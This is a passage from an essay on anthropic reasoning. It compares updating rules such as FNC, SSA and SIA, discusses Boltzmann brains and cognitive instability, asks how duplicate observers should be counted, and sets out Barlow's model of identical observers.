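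Burock supports the charge with an example of two robots lost in a library. Robot A finds a map marked "You are here", sets its variable "Robot_A_Location" to that point and finds its way out. He concludes that indexical information needs no special first-person quality. The example shows that a machine can use such information without a mind separate from its body. But the variable's name already includes the information that this robot is Robot A, which the three robots with identical programs lacked. So a person need not be a dualist to think that indexical information matters.

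The other half of the dilemma is less damaging than it looks. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* allows sampling rocks, and treats this as a strength because we can then reason about life in the universe without knowing whether dogs, ants or language models are conscious. Burock is right that a theory must be able to represent the evidence before it can assign that evidence a probability. But a bridge rule provides this representation, and we need one even for a temperature reading.

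Burock also denies that one's existence supports theories with more observers. Suppose a forest contains a pack of either five wolves or ten, with equal probability, and someone is certain to show me a wolf. Seeing it is not evidence about the size of the pack. If both packs lived in the forest and I spotted a wolf at random, it would more likely belong to the larger pack. Burock thinks the Presumptuous Philosopher is in the first situation, because one universe or the other already exists and he was guaranteed to observe himself in it. That guarantee is the point in dispute, as it was for the prisoner facing the firing squad.

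### How much each rule needs to know

The definition matters more under some rules than others. Suppose there are 10¹⁰⁰ equally likely sets of data that a person could have, and two theories, A and B, start with equal probability. Any theory with people predicts 10 billion of them, and the reference class includes all observers. The table shows the odds in three cases if the doubtful systems count as observers.

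| Theory A | Theory B | FNC | SSA with SIA | SSA alone, or FIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, with 99 thermostats each | People, with one thermostat each | Even | Even | 50 to 1 for B |
| People, with 99 replayed recordings of each brain | People only | Even | 100 to 1 for A | Even |
| No people, but a book for every possible set of data | People only | 10⁹⁰ to 1 for A | 10⁹⁰ to 1 for A | Even |

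If thermostats and recordings don't count as observers, every rule gives even odds in the first two rows. If books don't count, theory A in the last row has no observers, so my existence refutes it.

Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC) requires us to decide whether a system is an observer only if it has my data, which no thermostat does. The recordings don't change its answer either, because they exist only if the person does. But in the last row, the answer depends heavily on whether a book can be an observer. If it can, a lifeless library is certain to contain my observations, while a world of 10 billion people almost certainly wouldn't.

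Applying the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) or Full Indexical Conditioning (FIC) requires deciding whether each borderline case belongs in the reference class. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* describes FIC as equivalent to running a simulation of the universe in which "beings (or some other objects of interest)" may arise. If any do, the program picks one at random and returns its details. The program therefore needs a rule for recognising these objects. The rule must either include or exclude thermostats, though it doesn't have to recognise consciousness. In the first row, whether thermostats are included changes the odds by a factor of 50.

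*The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) aims to derive the probabilities of quantum experiments from how many times each observer's computation runs in the world. A definition that counted rocks as observers would therefore change the theory's predictions.

Tomasik suggests sampling pieces of the physical world instead of observers. Suppose each universe is a string of bits, and I can see three neighbouring bits, 111. On one hypothesis the universes are 01001, 10000 and 1010011101, which contain 14 runs of three neighbouring bits, one of them 111. On the other hypothesis they are 11111, 10111 and 110100111, where 5 of the 13 runs are 111. Seeing 111 favours the second hypothesis by a little over five to one, and I don't have to decide which strings contain observers. Extra thermostats don't change the result either, if they only replace other matter.

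This method has its own problems. Suppose two theories predict the same people, but one adds a vast amount of empty space. The larger universe has a lower density of what I see, so under this method we would reject it without any astronomical evidence. We also have to decide which part of the world counts as "what I see". Tomasik asks why the sample should be three bits long and not two or four, and he later came to think most of this reasoning was partly confused.

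Even someone using FNC has to decide what counts as their data. Two computer programs can compare their stored records, after converting them to the same format if necessary. But a person has forgotten many experiences, and others survive only as small changes in the connections between neurons. Page takes an observation to be everything that someone is conscious of at once, which makes different observations mutually exclusive. Tomasik objects that consciousness may not have such clear boundaries. Suppose that Bob and Joe have identical experiences, except that there is a small yellow duck at the edge of Bob's vision. Bob's early visual processing responds to the duck, but he never notices it and it doesn't affect his thoughts. Tomasik would say that Bob and Joe can't tell themselves apart, although a complete record of their brains would show a difference.

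## When another observer has observed the same thing

Tomasik's yellow duck example raised the question of what an observation includes. Existential evidence requires that somebody observed what I observed. That could mean that they had the same sensations, apparent memories and thoughts, or that they were also in the same surroundings. Suppose an astronomer reads 2.7 kelvin on a working instrument. Far away, drifting particles happen to form an exact duplicate of her brain, which seems to remember the same reading and dissolves a second later. Philosophers disagree about whether the duplicate has the same evidence as the astronomer.

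### How things seem and what one knows

If evidence consists of how things seem, the duplicate has all of the astronomer's evidence. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds instead that a person's evidence is what the person knows. On his view, the astronomer's evidence includes the fact that her instrument read 2.7. The duplicate lacks this evidence because it never had an instrument, and nobody can know something false. Elga (2025) points out in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* that a theory like Williamson's gives ordinary people plenty of evidence about phones and tables, and that this evidence rules out their being isolated brains.

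This makes "someone observed what I observed" harder to satisfy, because deceived duplicates no longer count. But in a large universe, the measurement still isn't evidence when stated as "someone observed this", because some of Bostrom's chance-formed laboratories would contain working instruments that really read 2.7. The astronomer also still can't check that she isn't the duplicate, who would reason the same way and be wrong.

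*Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain* (Dogramaci and Schoenfield 2024) considers a view between these two, on which evidence is the content of an experience, such as "there is an apple", whether or not the experience is accurate. On this view, a deceived duplicate has the same evidence as the person who really sees an apple. The paper argues that this content can't just be that an apple exists somewhere, because that wouldn't give anyone a reason to reach for it.

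Their other argument, which they credit to John Pittard, uses an urn with three marbles, either two red and one blue or one red and two blue, with equal probability. Many people have already drawn a marble and put it back, and I am sure that somebody drew red and somebody drew blue. I now draw red. My credence in two red marbles should rise from 1/2 to 2/3, because my draw had a probability of 2/3 if there are two and 1/3 if there is one. But I was already certain that somebody drew red, so that can't be what I learned.

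The argument works against short existential statements. Neal's Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC) would instead condition on "somebody with all my memories drew red". If I probably have no duplicates, this statement was not certain beforehand, and conditioning on it gives a credence of very nearly 2/3. But FNC also leaves the credence at 1/2 if the universe is certain to contain duplicates of me who drew each colour.

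### Brains assembled by chance

Physicists call conscious beings like the astronomer's duplicate Boltzmann brains, after Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested in the 1890s that our region of the universe might be a chance departure from equilibrium. In 1931 Eddington pointed out a flaw in the suggestion. Small fluctuations are far more common than large ones, so a universe of this kind should contain only as much order as its observers need. In the limit, a typical observer in such a universe would be a lone brain.

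*Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll, 2017) estimates how many Boltzmann brains would form. In the nearly empty space of the far future, the chance that one forms in a given place and moment is about 1 in e to the power of 10⁶⁶. If the universe lasts only about as long as it already has, the part we can see will almost certainly never produce one. If it lasts for e to the power of 10¹²² seconds, that part will produce about e to the power of 10¹²² brains, compared with at most 10¹²⁴ ordinary observers by Carroll's estimate. The standard cosmological model arguably implies such a long future, although Carroll thinks the random fluctuations that produce the brains may die out.

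Even if I can see that I am not a floating brain, I could still be a fluctuation, because a fluctuation could also produce my body, my office and the radiation entering my telescope. Looking again a second later does not rule this out, even though radiation that appeared by chance would not be expected to persist. If the radiation is still there, I have a memory of a successful check, and in a universe like this nearly everyone with that memory is also a fluctuation.

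Conditioning on everything I remember therefore doesn't exclude the chance brains. Neal's rule uses only the fact that an observer with exactly my data exists. Carroll also attributes to Neal the assumption that I should reason as if I were chosen at random from all such observers, and this added assumption leads to the conclusion that I am almost certainly a chance brain.

Carroll argues that nobody can reasonably accept this conclusion. Suppose a physicist accepts the long-lived universe because of her astronomical data, and infers that she is probably a chance brain. Then her memories of the data, her knowledge of physics and her confidence in the calculation are probably random, so she no longer has a reason to believe in the long-lived universe. Carroll calls such theories cognitively unstable, because "they cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed".

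This doesn't show that the theory is false. Carroll recommends giving it a prior of zero, or very close to zero. Srednicki and Hartle would let us keep the theory and assume that we are not among the fluctuations. Carroll regards that as cheating, because it relies on a fact about our position that nobody in that position could check.

Carroll's remedy is drastic too, because it would rule out cosmological models that otherwise fit the observations, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes. How long the universe lasts doesn't depend on whether its inhabitants could justifiably believe it. Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that these models are unstable but finds it disturbing to need an extra principle, and argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject them.

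### Can evidence show that it is itself unreliable?

Elga uses an imaginary drug called Labelscramble to argue that the instability is an illusion. You swallow a pill from a bottle that you think contains aspirin. Then you read the label, which describes Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. Neither believing the label nor disbelieving it seems stable, because if you believe it, you must also believe you have taken a drug that makes labels untrustworthy, and if you don't believe you have taken the drug, you have no reason to distrust the label.

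A Bayesian calculation removes the puzzle. If you were certain beforehand that only Labelscramble could make you see those words, then seeing them should make you certain that you took it. You would not have seen them otherwise, and this reasoning doesn't depend on your being able to read labels correctly.

Suppose instead that the drug makes people see 100 random letters and spaces, and that a careless pharmacist might have put the label of any of 10,000 real drugs on the bottle. The words you saw had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴³ if you took Labelscramble and 10⁻⁴ if the pharmacist made a mistake. The label is overwhelming evidence that you did not take Labelscramble, but it is also good evidence that something is wrong.

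Chance brains resemble this second version. Random processes can produce any experience a brain can have, and most of these experiences would be incoherent. An ordinary observer's experiences have to fit a real environment, so an ordinary observer is much more likely than a chance brain to have an orderly experience like mine.

An example with invented numbers shows how much then depends on the updating rule. Suppose the universe is initially equally likely to be small or large, and either way it contains a million ordinary observers, one of whom has my data. If it is large, it also contains 10¹⁵ chance brains. One in a trillion of these has my data, so 1,000 of them do.

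| Rule | Small universe, ordinary observer | Large universe, ordinary observer | Large universe, chance brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling (SSA), all conscious beings | 0.999999 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |
| SSA with Self-Indication (SIA) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 |
| FNC | 1/2 | 1/2 in total | (not divided) |
| A prior that strongly favours being an ordinary observer | 1/2 | 1/2 | almost 0 |

Elga uses a rule like the one in the first row. On those assumptions I should conclude that the universe is small, even if the astronomical data seem to suggest otherwise. If the data were strong enough to outweigh this effect, explanations such as madness or an elaborate conspiracy would become serious competitors. I should then think that something is badly wrong, but not be confident that I am a chance brain. None of these conclusions is unstable. But the first row lets us reject a large universe because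 its extra inhabitants are unlike us, and Hartle and Srednicki objected to this reasoning as presumptuous in the case of the jovians.

The second row is worse under SIA, which weights worlds by the number of matching observers. Carroll notes that SIA cancels the penalty against universes full of chance brains. Here it makes me almost certain that I am a chance brain.

Dogramaci and Schoenfield defend a view like the one in the last row. They assume that, before hearing any cosmology, I was justifiably very confident that I am an ordinary observer. If the odds that I am a chance brain were 1 to 100, my evidence would bring them to even only if it were 100 times as probable for a chance brain as for an ordinary observer. It is less probable for a chance brain, so the odds fall. My evidence can still strongly support a universe full of chance brains.

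Dogramaci and Schoenfield argue that my evidence can support such a universe, and such a universe can make it more likely that I am a chance brain, without my evidence supporting that I am one. On a roulette wheel, for example, "1 or 2" raises the probability of "2 or 3", and "2 or 3" raises the probability of "3 or 4", but "1 or 2" rules out "3 or 4".

Their reply shows that we can avoid scepticism without giving up the cosmological theory, but it requires a prior under which one ordinary observer counts for far more than 1,000 chance brains with the same data. Carroll would call this cheating as well. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* gives the best reason for accepting such a prior. Someone with no preference for simple patterns would have to conclude that she was probably a Boltzmann brain, even in a universe that contained none. We already need that preference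 to make ordinary predictions, so it isn't a special exemption for cosmology.

### Memory and the second law

The argument about chance brains also relies on physics we learned from records of the past. Entropy measures how disordered a system is, and the second law of thermodynamics implies that it almost always increases. But the underlying laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time.

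A simple model shows why this causes trouble. A hundred coins lie on a table, and every second, for a long time now, someone has picked one at random and turned it over. At noon, 90 of them show heads. The next coin turned over has a 90% chance of being one of those, which would leave 89 heads a second later. The process looks the same in reverse, so there is also a 90% chance that there were 89 heads a second before noon. Disorder therefore probably increases in both directions from noon. But if we also know that all 100 coins showed heads twelve seconds before noon, there were probably 91 heads a second before noon.

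*Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law* (Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst, 2025) treats the entropy of the universe in this way. If we condition only on its present low value, the order around us is most probably a recent fluctuation and our memories are false. If we condition instead on very low entropy at the Big Bang, we get the second law. The paper also describes an intermediate hypothesis that conditions on the entropy in the year 1000. The mathematics of the process doesn't determine which date to choose.

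They also identify circular reasoning in the standard argument for Boltzmann brains. Laws relate what happens at different times, so data from a single moment can't establish them. To learn the laws from experiments, we need to know how the experiments were set up, and for that we rely on memories and records. If we assume that these are reliable, we can infer the laws, but we have also assumed that we are not Boltzmann brains. If we don't assume it, we have no reason to accept the laws that the argument depends on.

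Wolpert and colleagues argue that the probability we assign to being chance brains has to depend on what we have reason to accept, even if the laws hold whether or not anyone knows them. Their argument is similar to Carroll's, but their conclusion is more cautious. A circular argument doesn't support its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true, so they take no position on whether we are chance brains. They apply the same standard to the second law, since we can't use records to prove the law if we need the law to trust the records.

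For an ordinary measurement, "I remember reading 2.7" and "I read 2.7" are different pieces of evidence. A brain formed by chance could have the same memory without ever having read 2.7, so inferring the second from the first requires an assumption about memory that present experience can't justify.

### How fine the match must be

Even if evidence is how things seem, we have to decide how closely another observer's experience must match mine. Neal put the number of observers in the observable universe at up to 10⁴². Suppose a description consists of independent yes-or-no details, and each observer has a 50% chance of matching each one.

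| Details in the description | Expected matches among 10⁴² observers |
|---|---|
| 100 | 800 billion |
| 140 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

A couple of hundred independent details are therefore enough to make a second match very unlikely. A person's memories contain many more, so under FNC it rarely matters whether we include something as slight as the duck. But in Carroll's long-lived universe, even a description of 10³⁰ bits, enough to list every atom in a brain, would fit an enormous number of brains.

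The probability that existential evidence gives depends on whether two observers can make the same observation, and sometimes a single detail determines whether they can. In Lacki's example, Beauty could not hear the same word on both days, and existential evidence gave a single awakening a probability of exactly 1/3. In Armstrong's example, two copies could see the same random bit, and existential evidence gave a single copy a probability of 2/5.

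*Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (Barlow 2025) proves in general that if no two observers in the same world can make the same observation, conditioning on "someone observed this" gives the same probabilities for facts about the world as SSA with SIA gives for "I observed this". This explains why FNC usually agrees with SSA with SIA, and why a vague description can give almost any answer between that combination's answer and the answer from no evidence.

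It would be a mistake to make an observer's evidence unique by adding facts the observer can't detect. Two brains might differ by one atom without any difference in how things seem. If I included that atom's position in my evidence, I wouldn't know which version of the evidence to use, just as the program in robot B could not use the robot's name.

### Counting duplicates

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether there are two experiences or one when two brains are in the same conscious state. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification, and argues for Duplication.

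Part of the argument is ethical. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain. In an infinite universe that already contained every possible brain state, nobody could cause any pain.

In a universe large enough to contain every observation, Bostrom's own solution requires that, if the true value is 2.7, experiences of reading 2.7 are much more common than experiences of reading 3.1. Under Unification, each exact type of experience occurs only once, however many brains have it. There are presumably as many exact ways of seeming to read 3.1 as of seeming to read 2.7, so neither reading would be more common, and the measurement would be useless as evidence.

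This is a good reason to count brains when we weigh evidence, but it doesn't quite establish Duplication. Even if two brains shared a single experience, they could still be two centres that I might occupy. Bostrom acknowledges that defenders of Unification might find another way to avoid the problem, though he expects it to be less natural.

To find out when one mind becomes two, Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious program. An imaginary plane divides every wire lengthwise, and no current happens to cross it. Drawing the plane changes nothing. Engineers then insert a thin sheet of insulation along the plane and later move the two halves far apart. Bostrom thinks the second mind appears when they insert the insulation, because current could no longer get around a blockage in one half by crossing into the other, and each half would respond to its own inputs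 independently.

This answers part of Kosoy's objection to counting copies. A thicker wire doesn't add an observer, because its halves don't work independently. A computer that doubles each small component and merges the results before the next step doesn't add one either, because no single component does enough to support an experience. If engineers instead run longer stretches of the computation twice before merging the results, parts of the experience occur twice.

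The harder cases involve imperfect insulation, which a signal has some chance of crossing at each moment. The halves act as one machine if that chance is high and as two if it is zero. Bostrom sees no plausible point in between at which a whole second mind could suddenly appear, so he concludes that the number of experiences can be a fraction. Similarly, a single computer whose components follow their rules only with some probability, but happen to get everything right, might produce 0.85 of an experience. The experience would feel no different to the subject, but there would be less of it, as there is less pain when one person suffers instead of two.

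The role of the insulation troubles me more than the fractions do. The current in each half can be the same before and after the engineers insert the insulation, so the number of minds depends on what would have happened if something had gone wrong. Maudlin's machines raised the same difficulty.

The updating rules differ in how much they depend on the number of observers who have observed the same thing. Suppose there are two equally likely theories, one in which my program runs once and another in which it runs on two insulated machines. Both theories include billions of other observers.

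| | FNC | SSA, all observers | SSA with SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only my program runs twice | Even | 2 to 1 for the second run | 2 to 1 |
| Everyone's program runs twice | Even | Even | 2 to 1 |

If we count experiences instead of machines, all six entries become even under Unification. If imperfect insulation gives 1.78 experiences, each 2 becomes 1.78. FNC requires only one match, and so does Kosoy's test for whether a world runs a program. The total weight need not change under UDASSA, as with Christiano's split computer.

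### Barlow's model of identical observers

Barlow traces many of these disagreements to an unstated assumption in ordinary statistics. A classical observer exists before an experiment begins, and the outcome doesn't affect whether she exists. An anthropic observer's existence, or the number of her copies, depends on the outcome. Barlow puts both kinds of observer in one mathematical model.

The model is a set of cells labelled on the outside. A random process determines which cells are occupied. The occupants are identical and can't see the labels. A classical observer outside knows the probabilities and can telephone any cell to find out whether it is occupied. An occupant has to assign probabilities both to what the world is like and to which cell she is in.

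Apart from a technical condition about impossible events, Barlow considers three principles:

- Indifference: an occupant who knows exactly which cells are occupied gives each of them the same probability of being hers.
- Equivalent information: an occupant who knows her cell's label agrees about the world with a classical observer who has learned that this cell is occupied.
- The Principal Principle: before learning her label, an occupant gives the same probabilities to facts about the world as a classical observer who knows only that somebody exists.

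Each sounds reasonable, but in Sleeping Beauty any two of them determine the answer and exclude the third.

| Principles kept | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference and equivalent information | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Indifference and the Principal Principle | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Equivalent information and the Principal Principle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The last row is awkward for people who want to give heads a probability of 1/2 both before and after Beauty learns that it is Monday. Under the ordinary rules of probability, she could hold both values only if she were certain on waking that it was Monday.

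Barlow proves that all three principles can hold together only if the number of observers is fixed, apart from the possibility that there are none. If we keep the first two, there is a single solution, under mild conditions that all the examples Barlow has seen in the literature meet. The probability of any fact F about the world is

P(F) = E(X if F is true, otherwise 0) / E(X)

where X is the number of observers and E is the average over worlds. This weights each world by the number of observers in it, so it is SIA in a different form. Once an occupant has seen something, the same formula applies with X as the number of observers who see it.

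Barlow's case for this solution rests on equivalent information, which resembles Neal's argument about Beauty and the Prince. Pittard's example makes the alternative look especially strange. Researchers secretly choose one of four people as the Waker. Three times during the night, they wake the Waker with a different one of the others, then make both forget it. Alice wakes and finds Beth awake too, so one of them is the Waker. By symmetry, each should give herself a probability of 1/2. But if both are halfers, Alice gives herself 1/4 and Beth 3/4, Beth does the reverse, and talking doesn't help them agree. Pittard accepts this result.

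Barlow also shows that when observers wake in a fixed order, as in Sleeping Beauty, equivalent information amounts to giving future random events their usual probabilities. Anyone who rejects it therefore has the same problem Lewis has with the coin that is still untossed on Monday. This argument is stronger than the telephone call alone. As Barlow admits, "I am in cell 1" and "cell 1 is occupied" are not perfectly parallel, because I can be in only one cell but several can be occupied.

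The model gives a different answer from Hartle and Srednicki's for the universe of red and blue cycles. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles, nearly all of them contain observers, and only one is red on the some-red theory. If we treat seeing red as existential evidence, meaning only that someone observes red, that theory has a probability of about 1/2. Barlow gets 1/1,001, as would a halfer using the model. Barlow says the original calculation confuses "we exist and observe red" with "someone exists and observes red". Hartle and Srednicki chose the existential reading deliberately, so I think the disagreement is about what the evidence is. But Barlow is right that the existential evidence is weaker than what we observe.

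When Barlow applies the model to the abundance of life, an occupant who weights worlds by their number of observers learns as much from her own existence as a classical observer learns from inspecting one planet and finding life. A halfer learns almost nothing from her own existence if there are many planets. With only one planet, the two agree, and both learn something from existing even though neither could have observed her own absence. This supports Weisberg against Sober in the firing squad dispute.

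The halfer's answer has another problem if the universe has two zones with equally many planets. Suppose the chance of life on a planet is 0.001 in the first zone, and either 0.001 or 0.1 in the second, with equal probability. A halfer who doesn't know her zone gives each value for the second zone a probability of 1/2. If she then learns that she is in the first zone, she becomes 98% confident that life is rare in the second, without having looked at it. Someone who weights worlds by their number of observers returns to 1/2 when she learns she is in the first zone.

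Some practical questions don't depend on this choice. In Barlow's simplified multiverse, each universe has its own cosmological constant, and if there are enough universes, both approaches predict the same distribution for the value an observer will measure.

The model requires the expected number of observers to be finite, and Barlow accepts that its preferred solution leads to the Presumptuous Philosopher. Applied to the universe with 1,000 matching chance brains, it also gives the 99.8% probability of being one of them. That may be a reason to doubt one of its principles in this case. Barlow allows that two situations with the same mathematical description can deserve different levels of confidence in the principles. Indifference between an astronomer and a momentary brain is much harder to accept than between Monday and Tuesday.
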